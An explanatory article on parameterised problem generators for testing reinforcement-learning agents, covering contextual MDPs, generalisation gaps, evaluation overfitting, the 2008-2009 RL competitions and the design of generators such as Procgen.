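# Parameterised problem generators for testing the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents

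## What is a parameterised problem generator?

A parameterised problem generator is a program that produces many versions of one task by changing the task's parameters. A parameter might be the wind in a simulated helicopter flight or the position of the walls in a maze. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, researchers use generators to check whether a program that does well in one setting still does well when the setting changes. The phrase comes from *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009), which proposes replacing single test problems with such generators.

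### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent gets an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Most test tasks come in episodes, such as one game or one flight, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

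The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In an MDP the agent observes the full state, so it does not need memory. Some rule for choosing actions based only on the present state performs as well as any rule that also uses the past.

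CartPole is a small, widely used test task. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top of it, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023) sets out the usual rules. The agent observes the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing, but not the pole's length. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, so the return is roughly the number of steps for which the agent keeps the pole balanced. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or time runs out.

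### One program, many environments

An ordinary CartPole experiment uses one pole, and a generator supplies many. In the notation of Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), a generator is a pair

$$G = (\Theta, \mu)$$

where Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution over that set. Every element θ of Θ is a complete MDP, with its own transition probabilities and rewards. In practice θ is usually a short list of numbers or settings, the environment parameters. Filling in all of them gives one environment instance, which in games goes by the name of a level. The generator in the stepsize paper has two parameters. It draws the pole's length uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 metres and its mass uniformly from 0.1 to 2 kilograms, so Θ is a rectangle of possible poles and μ spreads its weight evenly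 over the rectangle.

The designer has to choose both Θ, which determines which variations are included, and μ, which determines how much each one counts. Keeping the same poles but drawing a long one nine times in ten creates a different generator, which may reverse the ranking of the same two agents.

Much of the literature calls the same object a contextual MDP, a term from Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. They call the environment parameters the context, c, and define a function that maps each c to an MDP. The states and actions are the same in all contexts, but the transition probabilities, rewards and starting states may differ. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a distribution p(c), which corresponds to μ, and include the context in the state. The full state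 is then a pair (s, c), and the probability of moving from (s, c) to (s′, c′) is zero whenever c′ differs from c, so a pole's length, for example, can change only between episodes. This makes the whole generator a single large decision process in which every episode starts with a draw from μ.

The rule is a simplification, because payloads shift and batteries run down while a robot is working. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, criticises the field for treating context as static. Most tests still follow the rule. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, let the pole's length change during training episodes but test every policy on poles of constant length, because they want to know how well it copes with fixed dynamics, not how well it tracks changing ones.

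Scoring a policy on a generator takes one more definition. Let R(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on instance θ. The policy's score on the whole generator is the average of this quantity over μ:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\left[R(\pi, \theta)\right]$$

An evaluator estimates it by drawing some instances, running a number of episodes on each and averaging. When the training instances and the test instances differ, the evaluator can also compute the generalisation gap, which Kirk and colleagues define as

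$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

A large positive gap means the policy does much better on the instances it trained on than on the others. The gap cannot replace the test score, because even an agent that acts at random will usually have a gap near zero.

### Three poles

Take an invented CartPole generator with three pole lengths, each with probability one third, and a limit of 200 steps per episode. Two trained policies get these average returns:

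| Policy | Short pole | Middle pole | Long pole | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 200 | 20 | 140 |
| B | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

An evaluator who tests only the middle pole sees A score 200 against B's 150 and picks A. Averaged over the generator's three poles, B wins by 150 to 140. A beats B with perfect scores on the short and middle poles, but it drops the long pole almost at once. A is still the better choice for someone who will only ever balance short and middle poles, so the three-pole generator is the wrong test for that person.

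The ranking also depends on μ. If the long pole comes up with probability p, the expected return of A is 200 − 180p, while B's is always 150. The two are equal at p = 5/18, or about 0.28, so B ranks higher when a third of the episodes have long poles, but A ranks higher, by 155 to 150, when a quarter do. If both policies were trained only on the short and middle poles and tested on the long one, the generalisation gap would be 200 − 20 = 180 for A and zero for B.

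### A finished policy or a learning method

A and B have finished training and do not change during the test. A generator can also test the learning method that produced them, and the two tests can give quite different results.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of programs that learn how to learn, define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function f that maps data to a policy. To test a policy, the evaluator runs it on a new θ and records the return. To test a learning method, the evaluator gives f a new θ, lets it gather data there over a series of episodes, and scores the policies that it produces along the way. With H episodes on each instance, of which the opening K are free practice, their measure comes to

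$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\left[\sum_{k=K+1}^{H} R_k(f, \theta)\right]$$

where R_k is the return in the k-th episode. Setting K = 0 means that mistakes made while learning count in full, as they would for a helicopter that crashes while it is finding out about the wind.

A method might need 500 episodes to master a pole of any length. The policy it learned on the middle pole may still fail on the long one, as A does, but the same method reaches 200 when given 500 episodes with the long pole. The method is then robust even though the policy is fragile, and a report that gives only one of these results will mislead a reader who wanted the other.

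The early proposals were meant for testing learning methods. In the helicopter task that Whiteson and colleagues describe, the wind differed in each trial and was unknown to the agent, which had to adapt while it flew. Their 2009 paper claimed that, outside degenerate cases, no fixed policy does well across many settings. That claim is too strong for some tasks. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) points out that standard algorithms given no information about the context can generalise well in CartPole, probably because similar pushes will balance poles of many lengths.

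The later work surveyed by Kirk and colleagues tests finished policies "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the test instances. Kirk and colleagues prefer this because current algorithms are often too slow or too unsafe to learn while deployed in the real world, and because an auditor would probably have to recheck a policy after every update.

The distinction between the two kinds of test is not sharp, because a policy with a memory can change its behaviour during an episode while its program stays the same. Kirk and colleagues allow this, provided that all the adaptation happens within one episode. Beck and colleagues note that a learning method and the policy it adjusts can together count as one policy that depends on the whole history. In practice, the tests differ in whether the evaluator wipes the agent's memory after each episode or only after a series of episodes on the same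 instance.

### Hidden parameters and memory

An environment is partially observable when the agent cannot see all of the state, and its model is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A generator with hidden parameters is an example, as Whiteson and colleagues noted in 2011, because the state includes θ, which stays constant through the episode and is never visible to the agent. Memory is useless to an agent that sees the full state, but it can help here.

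Biedenkapp gives about the smallest possible example. The context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An agent therefore needs to know the context to know the right action. If an episode lasts ten steps and its context is equally likely to be 0 or 1, any policy without memory averages a total reward of 5. An agent that remembers its first action and the resulting reward can choose correctly on the other nine steps, for an average of 9.5. An agent that sees the context can get 10.

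Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) give the general result in *Contextualize Me*. For any two contexts, either a single policy that ignores the context is optimal in both, or there is at least one "conflict state", reachable in both, where the best action differs. An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if the policy receives the context as an input. In the three-pole example, an agent that could tell the poles apart could follow A on the short and middle poles and B on the long one, averaging about 183.

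A policy with memory can infer some of what the current observation leaves out. A long pole falls more slowly than a short one, so pushing the pole and watching it for a few steps reveals something about its length. Murphy describes two common ways to add memory: giving the policy the last few observations instead of one, or using a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that the context is fully observable. *When to ASK* (2026) does not assume that the policy sees the context, and notes that two contexts can produce the same observation.

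Showing the agent everything does not fully solve the problem either. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent with a limited number of training instances will be unsure which rules hold on a new one, and that this uncertainty acts like a hidden parameter. They demonstrate this with a game in which the agent sees a picture and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. The picture determines the answer, so nothing is hidden, and the best policy on the training pictures is to name the category immediately. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to do this, but when it misjudged a new picture, it repeated the same wrong guess at every step. A version that ruled out its failed guesses performed equally well in training and better on the test. They show that the best policy for unseen instances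 generally needs memory, and that the best policy without memory generally has to act partly at random.

It is harder to say how much hidden parameters reduce performance in practice. Benjamins and colleagues drew 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75, trained one CartPole agent on all of them without telling it the length, and trained a separate agent for each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and finished around 40% fewer episodes. The missing information and the difficulty of training one network on 64 tasks could each have contributed to this gap, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

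Mráz and Biedenkapp come closer, since they trained agents on the same poles with and without the length as an input. With constant lengths in training, the agents that saw the length scored 429 and the others 410, but the two groups overlapped across repeated runs. On a racing task, where the hidden parameter was a sideways shift in the car's load, the extra input lowered the score from 104 to −86. The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which training does not always find.

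## Why were generators proposed in place of fixed test problems?

Problem generators predate their use in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, optimisation researchers usually tested a new algorithm on problem instances from earlier studies. This made results easy to compare, but it also allowed people to tailor their algorithms to those instances over the years. In *Using Problem Generators to Explore the Effects of Epistasis*, De Jong, Potter and Spears (1997) proposed using generators to study evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, drop the worse ones and make new ones by altering or combining the rest. They described three generators for studying how epistasis, the degree to which the value of one part of a solution depends on the other parts, affects these algorithms. A generator suits this kind of question because the researcher can raise one property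 of the problem step by step and see where the algorithm starts to fail.

Degraeve and Schrage (1997) accepted that generators are a convenient source of test problems but advised using them only as a last resort, and only if the generator produces identical instances on different computers.

### Falkenauer and Gent

The argument about overfitting to benchmarks started with bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible. Falkenauer had published a set of test problems, five of which were still open. Ian Gent solved all five, by hand or with very simple methods, and some of his programs found better packings up to 10,000 times faster. He concluded that the problems were too easy and that researchers should test on hard ones.

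In his reply, *On method overfitting* (1998), Falkenauer agreed that benchmarks should be hard but thought Gent had missed a more important point. He argued that a method should be useful for more than beating one benchmark, and that concentrating on a particular set of problems can easily lead to publications of little practical use. Gent answered in *A Response to "On method overfitting"* (1999) that general methods can overfit benchmarks just as special-purpose ones can.

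Gent's answer applies to reinforcement learning, where most methods are general but have many settings. In 2009, Whiteson and colleagues adopted Falkenauer's term and counted each combination of settings as a separate algorithm. Even a simple method requires its user to choose a learning rate, an exploration rule and initial estimates. Researchers commonly tried many combinations on each test problem and reported the best one. The published score didn't reflect how much searching it took or the chance that the best combination would fail on a slightly different problem.

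### What a designer learns from a simulator

By 2011, Whiteson and colleagues were using the term "environment overfitting" for cases where a designer has tailored a learning method so closely to its test environment that it does badly on other environments for which it was intended. They argued that reinforcement learning is especially prone to this because of what designers can find out before the test.

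In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the designer normally has limited data and cannot be sure what process produced it, so the safest choice is a method that copes with every plausible process. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually has the simulator itself, often the same public program that the evaluator will use. The designer can run it without limit, trying different learning rates and ways of describing the state, and learn a little more about the environment each time. By the time of the test, the agent may have little left to discover. The score then reflects an inseparable mix of what the agent learned and what its designer already knew.

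An extreme example uses Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The agent loses a point on every step until it reaches the top. Researchers have long known the optimal policy, so anyone could submit a "learning algorithm" that follows this policy from the first episode and never changes it. No algorithm can beat it, and one that learns will lose extra points while it finds out what to do. A test on Mountain Car alone would therefore rank this program at the top, although it learns nothing and would fail on almost any other task.

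Whiteson and colleagues assume in their analysis that a self-interested designer wants the highest possible score, but they thought that bias in practice is mostly unintentional. They also accepted that results from a single environment can be informative if designers make an honest effort to ignore what they know about it. However, readers cannot check this effort, and well-meaning designers may use their knowledge without noticing.

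The 2009 paper gives a further reason for concern. Reinforcement-learning agents often have to earn reward while they are still learning, so they must explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently. An overfitted method can skip most of this exploration because its designer has in effect already done it. When the problem changes, someone has to tune the method again. Retuning a supervised method mostly takes computing time, but retuning a helicopter controller that learns in flight leads to bad flights, since the only way to find out that a setting is poor is to fly with it.

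### Fitting and overfitting

Specialising a method for one kind of problem is often the best way to do well on it, so Whiteson and colleagues distinguished fitting from overfitting. They defined both relative to a target distribution, which is the range of environments the method is meant for, weighted by how much each one matters. Fitting is always desirable, because it improves performance on the target distribution even though it worsens performance in other environments. Overfitting improves performance on the test but worsens it on the target distribution, which is always undesirable.

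A helicopter controller that works in light wind and crashes in a gale is well fitted if its designer intended it only for calm days, but overfitted if its designer intended it for all weather and tested it only on calm days. The controller and its test score are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which it is without knowing the target distribution, which a generator specifies explicitly.

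Whiteson and colleagues also argued that the target distribution for a learning method will usually contain more than one environment. An agent learns in order to become less uncertain about its environment. If there is only one possible environment and the designer knows it, the designer can calculate a good policy in advance and the agent has nothing left to learn. This is true even if the environment includes random events such as gusts of wind, because once an agent knows the odds of a gust, more data will not help it predict the next one.

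Designers can still tailor their methods to a generator, and the 2009 paper encourages them to. Even after a thousand draws from μ, an agent cannot predict which instance will come next, so it still has to cope with the whole range. If the best methods approach the highest possible score, the evaluator can enlarge Θ. Whiteson and colleagues noted that Gent had similarly suggested renewing and expanding a public collection of data sets.

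### Open, secret and meta-generalised tests

Evaluators still have to decide how much to tell designers about the generator. In the open method, designers know the generator G and can tune on as many environments drawn from it as they like. The evaluator then tests each finished entry on new environments drawn from G. This protects against environment overfitting, because tuning to any single environment will hurt the score on the others. It also protects against data overfitting, in which a learned policy or classifier fits one sample of data but does badly on new data from the same source.

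The open method does not protect against errors in the generator G. An evaluator who has only a rough idea of the winds a helicopter will meet can build only a rough generator. A designer can then produce an agent that excels in the generated winds but does badly in the real ones, a problem Whiteson and colleagues call uncertainty overfitting.

In the secret method, designers are not shown G and receive only a fixed set of tuning environments, so they have to prepare for every generator that could plausibly have produced that set. The evaluator does not need to write down Θ and μ if someone can supply sample environments for tuning and testing. However, the method needs a trusted outsider to keep the secret and run the test. That is feasible for a competition, where all the entries arrive at about the same time, but much harder when researchers want to compare algorithms published years apart,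 because the secret would have to last that long.

The meta-generalised method tries to do without secrecy by adding another level. It uses a pair

$$H = (\Gamma, \tau)$$

where Γ is a set of generators and τ is a probability distribution over them. The evaluator draws one generator from τ, tests the agent on a series of environments from it, then draws another generator and repeats the process. Suppose that one generator represents a sheltered valley and another an exposed coast. An agent that has met strong winds in its first three environments can infer that it is probably on the coast and prepare for a strong wind in the fourth. If the evaluator mixed all the winds into one big generator and drew each environment independently, the first three winds would tell the agent nothing about the fourth. Learning about the generator is therefore part of this test, as well as learning about each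 environment.

| Method | What designers get | Types of overfitting it guards against | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | The generator, with unlimited draws | Data, environment | No protection if the generator is a poor model of the target |
| Secret | A fixed set of tuning environments | Data, environment, uncertainty | A trusted third party, and in practice a one-off test |
| Meta-generalised | The distribution over generators, with unlimited draws | Data, environment, uncertainty | Many more trials, and a formal model of the evaluator's own uncertainty |

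In their slides for the 2011 paper, Whiteson and colleagues recommended secret tests for one-off events and open tests otherwise. They thought the meta-generalised method could need too many trials to be practical in many cases. The method also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because somebody has to choose τ, and designers can tune to H as freely as they could to G. It protects against a wrong generator only if Γ contains something close to the right one.

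### The 2008 and 2009 competitions

Whiteson and colleagues helped to organise the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition and developed generators for it, partly to stop entrants from submitting policies hard-coded for particular events. Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010), in *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*, say that the organisers fundamentally redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods. The competition ran from November 2007 to July 2008 and ended with a workshop in Helsinki. The workshop programme, ICML's *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2008), lists six events: Mountain Car, Tetris, Helicopter, Keepaway, RTS and Polyathlon.

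In the helicopter event, the agent had to keep a simulated helicopter close to a fixed point for ten minutes. Ten times a second, it received nine numbers describing the helicopter's position and motion and set four controls. It lost more points the further these numbers were from their targets. A crash ended the episode and brought the worst possible penalty for all the remaining time, so a single crash could outweigh many good flights.

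Each environment had a steady wind, defined by its speed along two horizontal axes. The generator drew these two parameters uniformly from −5 to 5 metres per second. In line with the secret method, the organisers released ten sample environments but did not tell entrants these details. The final test had 15 runs of 1,000 episodes, each run with a new wind, and every episode counted towards the score.

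The winning team used evolutionary search to find neural-network policies. The search took tens of thousands of episodes, far more than a test run allowed, so the team did it beforehand and evolved one policy for each of the ten sample winds. In each test run, its agent flew one episode with each policy, then used the best one for the remaining 990. Trying them all was fairly safe because none had crashed in any of the sample winds. The choice still mattered, because a policy performed about ten times worse on average across all the winds than in the one it had evolved for.

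Six entries completed the test, and each of the others lost at least a hundred times as many points as the winner. A team from the Complutense University of Madrid ran its evolutionary search during the test, starting from a safe policy and allowing only very small changes. It kept pace with the winner for about a third of the test, then crashed three times and finished fourth.

The result only partly supports the 2009 paper's claim that doing well on a generator takes substantial learning. The winning agent adapted to each wind, and no competitor came close to it, but it only had to learn which of ten ready-made policies to use. It needed to learn so little because the generator's winds were mild enough for one policy to survive in all of them. The winning team later judged that the event was not varied enough.

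More learning could have improved on the winning method. After the competition, the team tried an agent that recorded a flight, used the recording to fit equations for the helicopter's motion, and evolved a new policy on this model. The agent beat the winning method in tests on 100 winds when it repeated this process after each flight, but did worse when it built its model from only one flight, because a single noisy recording sometimes gave a bad model.

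According to Whiteson, Tanner and White, the 2009 competition kept the evaluation framework but changed the events. In the new helicopter event, the wind rose and fell in waves during the flight. Both earlier approaches worked less well, because the equations assumed a roughly constant wind and trying out policies evolved for other winds now led to a crash in about 10% of runs. The 2008 winners combined the two approaches. Their agent first tried two policies that had never crashed in the sample environments, used the data from those flights to build a model and evolve three more, and kept the best of the five. If the helicopter entered a dangerous state, a cautious backup policy took over.

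This agent performed best in 19 of the 20 test runs. In the third episode of the last run, it crashed while trying out a new policy because the backup took over too late. It finished second, behind the team from Madrid, which had lost 85% more points over the first 19 runs. Later tests put its crash rate at about 1% of runs, which gives an 18% chance of at least one crash in 20. With a safer backup policy, it did not crash in 300 runs. Its own team had chosen the less safe backup because it scored better in the ten sample environments and never crashed there. Those samples turned out to be misleadingly easy, and the entrants had tuned their agents too closely to them even though the test itself was secret.

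### An experiment on adapting to unknown ranges

In their 2011 paper, Whiteson and colleagues used a variant of tile coding to illustrate a useful ability that a fixed test problem could never reveal. Tile coding is a simple way to store what an agent has learned. It lays several overlapping grids over the possible observations and keeps one number for each cell. To estimate the value of a situation, the agent adds the numbers in the cells that contain it.

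The designer has to set in advance the range of observations the grids cover. Suppose a grid has eight cells for a variable that runs from −1 to 1. If the designer knows that range, each cell is 0.25 wide. If the designer allows for −100 to 100, each cell is 25 wide and all the values that occur fall into two cells, so the agent can hardly tell one situation from another.

The variant adjusts the range automatically. It starts with the values it has observed, and when a value falls outside the current range, it stretches the grids and moves the stored numbers to the matching new cells. If several old cells map to one new cell, it averages their numbers.

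An ordinary test, which uses a single environment, cannot show the advantage of an adaptive grid over a fixed one. The designer can run the simulator a few times, note the largest and smallest values, and set the fixed grid's range from them. The adaptive grid can then at best match the fixed one. The advantage appears only if the designer cannot know the range beforehand, which requires a test with several environments whose ranges differ.

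Whiteson and colleagues built three such generators, based on Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Puddle World (crossing a field while avoiding puddles). Each environment varied in three ways:

- A random disturbance changed the effect of every action. The generator drew its maximum size N uniformly from 0 to 0.5, then drew the disturbance at each step uniformly from −N to N.
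- Random transformations scaled, shifted, inverted or bent the observations. All of them were reversible, so no information was lost, but the ranges differed enormously between environments.
- Episodes began either from a fixed state or from a random one, with equal probability.

The experiment compared three families of agents that differed only in how they set the range. The adaptive agents had no prior information about it. The baseline agents used one fixed range, the smallest that covered every environment tested. The "cheater" agents received the exact range for each environment, which no real agent would have.

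Every family was tuned over the same 3,024 configurations, which combined seven learning rates, nine values of λ (which controls how far back the agent assigns credit for a reward), four numbers of grids, four numbers of cells per variable and three grid layouts. Each configuration had one trial of 70,000 steps in each of 25 tuning environments, a total of 75,600 trials per family on each generator. The configuration with the highest average reward per completed episode then had one trial in each of 100 new environments.

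The baseline did badly on all three generators, as Whiteson and colleagues had expected. The adaptive agents did significantly better than the baseline on all three and roughly matched the cheaters. Counting which agent won in more environments, instead of averaging the rewards, led to the same conclusions. Tuning could not have fixed the baseline, because no single range suits all the environments.

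The comparison with the cheaters is weaker evidence than the comparison with the baseline. Whiteson and colleagues found no reliable difference between the adaptive agents and the cheaters in 100 environments, but this does not prove that the two are equally good. They called the setup artificial, since the variation did not represent any real uncertainty and they had chosen it to favour the adaptive approach. They wanted to show that a varied test can detect an advantage that would not show up in a single environment, not to recommend the adaptive method. Anyone who wants to use a generator as evidence about a particular application also has to find out whether the real task varies in this way.

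### From learning methods to finished policies

In the competitions and in the tile-coding experiment, agents kept learning while the evaluator scored them. Much of the later work, including the zero-shot tests that Kirk and colleagues survey, scored policies after training had ended. For example, AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, hosted a 2020 contest that used Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels. To evaluate generalisation, the organisers gave entrants 200 training levels of each game and limited training to 8 million steps per game.

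This change brings back the problem of data overfitting, which Whiteson and colleagues had largely set aside because an agent that learns during the test gets fresh data from the simulator. An agent that trains on 200 levels and then stops learning can memorise those levels and fail on new ones. If the whole generator counts as one large decision process, the 200 levels are a sample from it, and the failure is ordinary data overfitting.

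Environment overfitting also remains possible, because a designer can adjust a training method to a well-known generator indefinitely. Houghton and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* that entrants submit their learning procedures instead of trained agents. The organisers would then retrain each entry under controlled conditions, using a held-out test set. The AIcrowd contest also had four test environments that the organisers planned to publish only after it ended, similar to the secret method of 2011.

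## How is a generator designed?

A designer first has to decide what kind of robustness to test. Whiteson and colleagues wanted to know whether a learning method could cope with unfamiliar wind, so their 2008 helicopter generator varied only the wind. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011), in *Characterizing Reinforcement Learning Methods through Parameterized Learning Problems*, started from a survey of 25 practical applications, ranging from lift scheduling to the treatment of epilepsy. The agent could not observe the full state in 16 of them, and it relied on approximation in 22, usually because there were too many states to learn about each one separately. They then built a generator that could increase or reduce both difficulties.

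### What varies

A generator can change an environment's starting state (which includes the layout of a map), its dynamics, what the agent observes, or the reward. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation and found that 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, with 34 varying more than one of these. The imbalance probably has more to do with effort than with importance, because rearranging objects or recolouring a scene is much easier than building a physics engine with adjustable laws. As a result, researchers have had more opportunities to test agents on new layouts and colours than on new physics.

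A generator that varies the reward must also give the agent some indication of the current goal. Without it, even a perfect agent will have to guess which door to go for if the goal is the red door in one instance and the blue door in the next.

### The principle of unchanged optimality

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, turned this concern into a general rule that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test instance. Image classification meets this condition almost automatically. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when mirrored or darkened, so one classifier can be right about every version. Similarly, new background textures in a video game are harmless because they don't change the best moves.

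Hidden changes to the physics break the rule. In many tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. A single snapshot of these does not reveal the strength of gravity, which affects only how the velocities change. A policy without memory therefore has to respond to the same snapshot in the same way under low and high gravity, although the best actions differ.

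In an invented example, a robot can push off gently or hard. A gentle push earns 10 points in low gravity and nothing in high gravity, and a hard push does the reverse. The generator produces high gravity 60% of the time, but three of the five training instances happen to have low gravity. An agent that cannot detect gravity does best in training by always pushing gently, which earns 6 points on average. Over the whole generator, this policy averages only 4 points, while always pushing hard would average 6. More training on the same five instances would reinforce the mistake. An agent that can detect gravity can earn 10 points in every instance, so its best policy in training is also its best policy over the whole generator.

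This is roughly why Irpan and Song think breaking the principle turns a test of generalisation into something closer to a test of memorisation. They accept that a policy with the best average performance may be good enough for someone who only wants a robust agent. They also note that the principle doesn't guarantee success, because some policies will be perfect on the training instances and fail elsewhere. But at least a better policy exists for the agent to find.

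A designer can repair the benchmark by showing the agent the hidden parameter or by giving the agent memory. Irpan and Song describe one earlier system that trained a policy with the true parameters and, at test time, used a second model to estimate them from recent states and actions. In another, a recurrent policy learned to encode the parameters in its internal state without a separate model.

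Memory only partly makes up for a hidden parameter, because the agent has to act before it has any history to use. A designer who hides a parameter to test whether agents can infer it should therefore not expect even the best agent to perform as well as one that knows the parameter from the start.

### Ranges, probabilities and solvable instances

After choosing the parameters, the designer has to set their ranges and probabilities, which together make up Θ and μ. Even a uniform distribution involves choosing what to make uniform. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 generated video games. In Procgen's maze game, maze sizes range uniformly from 3×3 to 25×25, so small mazes come up as often as large ones. If every possible maze were equally likely, nearly all of them would be close to the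 maximum size, because there are vastly more possible large mazes than small ones.

Some parameter values produce instances that no agent can solve. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a maze made by placing blocks at random on a grid, where the blocks may seal off the goal or leave the agent with almost nothing to do. Designers usually choose a construction method that rules this out. Procgen's mazes use Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells and removes walls between unconnected areas until every cell can be reached. In Climber, a game about jumping up a series of platforms, the generator places each platform within reach. In Jumper, it roughens long vertical walls so that the agent can climb them, and never puts two spike obstacles side by side.

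Cobbe and colleagues did not prove that all levels are solvable, but they believe that more than 99% are. A few impossible levels hardly affect a comparison of agents' average scores, because every agent loses the same points on them. They matter more in a study of an agent's worst failures, which will include them.

### Difficulty and reference scores

Procgen has an easy and a hard mode, and the easy mode needs about an eighth of the computation for training. The labels describe the distribution of levels, and the difficulty of individual levels varies widely within both modes. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows an easy-mode level that is harder than one from hard mode.

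Grading individual instances gives finer control. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for Leaper, a Procgen game in which the agent crosses a road and hops over a river on floating logs. The method measures 300 levels on four scales, such as the number of car lanes, and divides each scale into three grades. This gives 3⁴ = 81 difficulty groups, averaging fewer than four levels each. The grading assumes, plausibly in the case of car lanes, that a higher value on any scale makes a level harder for agents.

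Raw returns are hard to interpret without reference scores. In a small environment, the designer can calculate what a random policy and an optimal policy would earn and rescale every return accordingly:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{optimal}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Kalyanakrishnan and Stone rescaled returns at every setting of their generator, so 0 always means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Large environments need substitutes for these reference points. For the bottom of the Procgen scale, Cobbe and colleagues used the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen. This is a stricter baseline than a random policy, because a blind policy can still learn which buttons usually help. In CoinRun, the blind policy scored 5 out of a maximum of 10, so a return of 7.5 is rescaled to 0.5.

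For 11 of the 16 games, the top of the scale is an obvious maximum score. For three others, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the highest achievable rewards. For the last two, they used the score of an agent trained for 8 billion steps with PPO, a standard training algorithm, because they judged from its play that it was very close to optimal. Each game has one pair of reference scores per difficulty mode, shared by all its levels, so the rescaled score does not correct for an unusually hard level.

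### Seeds and speed

The seed should reproduce the same instance for anyone who uses it. Degraeve and Schrage also set this condition for accepting generators in 1997. In Procgen, the seed fixes the level, and the game then responds deterministically to the agent's actions. In the Pac-Man-like game Chaser, the level's seed determines even the enemies' apparently random choices.

Seeds also make it less clear what counts as a new environment. Irpan and Song point out that a task with a random starting position can be treated as one random environment or as a family of deterministic ones, each with its own seed. An agent may fail to generalise because it has memorised a few starting positions and fails on all others, or because it handles every starting position but fails when gravity changes. A generator that varies only the seed of a single task can detect only the first kind of failure.

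A generator's speed matters because testing many instances multiplies an experiment's computing time. Procgen's games run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, including drawing the screen, but the recommended 200 million training steps on one game still take about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Training one agent on each of the 16 games therefore takes roughly 380 hours in total. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone used a far simpler task, but tuning and testing one method at one setting still took one to two hours with about 200 parallel processes. They therefore limited most training runs to 50,000 episodes, and this limit affected which method performed best.

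### A grid with five parameters

The task is a square grid with s cells on each side. The agent starts in a random cell and can move only north or east. The episode ends when it reaches the north or east edge. With s = 10, there are 81 cells where the agent must choose a move, and an episode lasts at most 17 steps. At the start of a training run, the generator gives each cell a fixed reward between 0 and 1, which the agent collects on entering. With probability p, a move north goes east instead, and a move east goes north. At p = 0.5 the agent's choices would make no difference, so p stays below 0.5.

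The parameter σ controls errors in what the agent observes. Before training, the generator draws a horizontal and a vertical offset from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and rounds them to whole cells. If the offsets are two cells west and one north, the position reported to the agent at each step is a random cell in a 3×2 rectangle with the true cell at one corner. The offsets do not change during the run, so the errors are consistently biased, like those of a badly calibrated sensor. In informal trials, Kalyanakrishnan and Stone found that biased errors tended to harm learning more than errors that average zero.

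The other two parameters limit how the agent can store what it learns. The agent uses a version of tile coding in which the generator scatters square tiles, each w cells wide, over the grid. Each tile holds one weight for "north" and one for "east". The agent adds up the weights of the tiles covering its observed cell and takes the direction with the higher total. The parameter χ is the number of tiles divided by the number of decision cells, so nine tiles on a grid with 36 such cells give χ = 0.25. With χ = 1 and w = 1, every cell has its own tile and the agent has an ordinary table. Wider tiles apply what the agent learns in one cell to neighbouring cells, while fewer tiles leave it less able to treat those cells differently.

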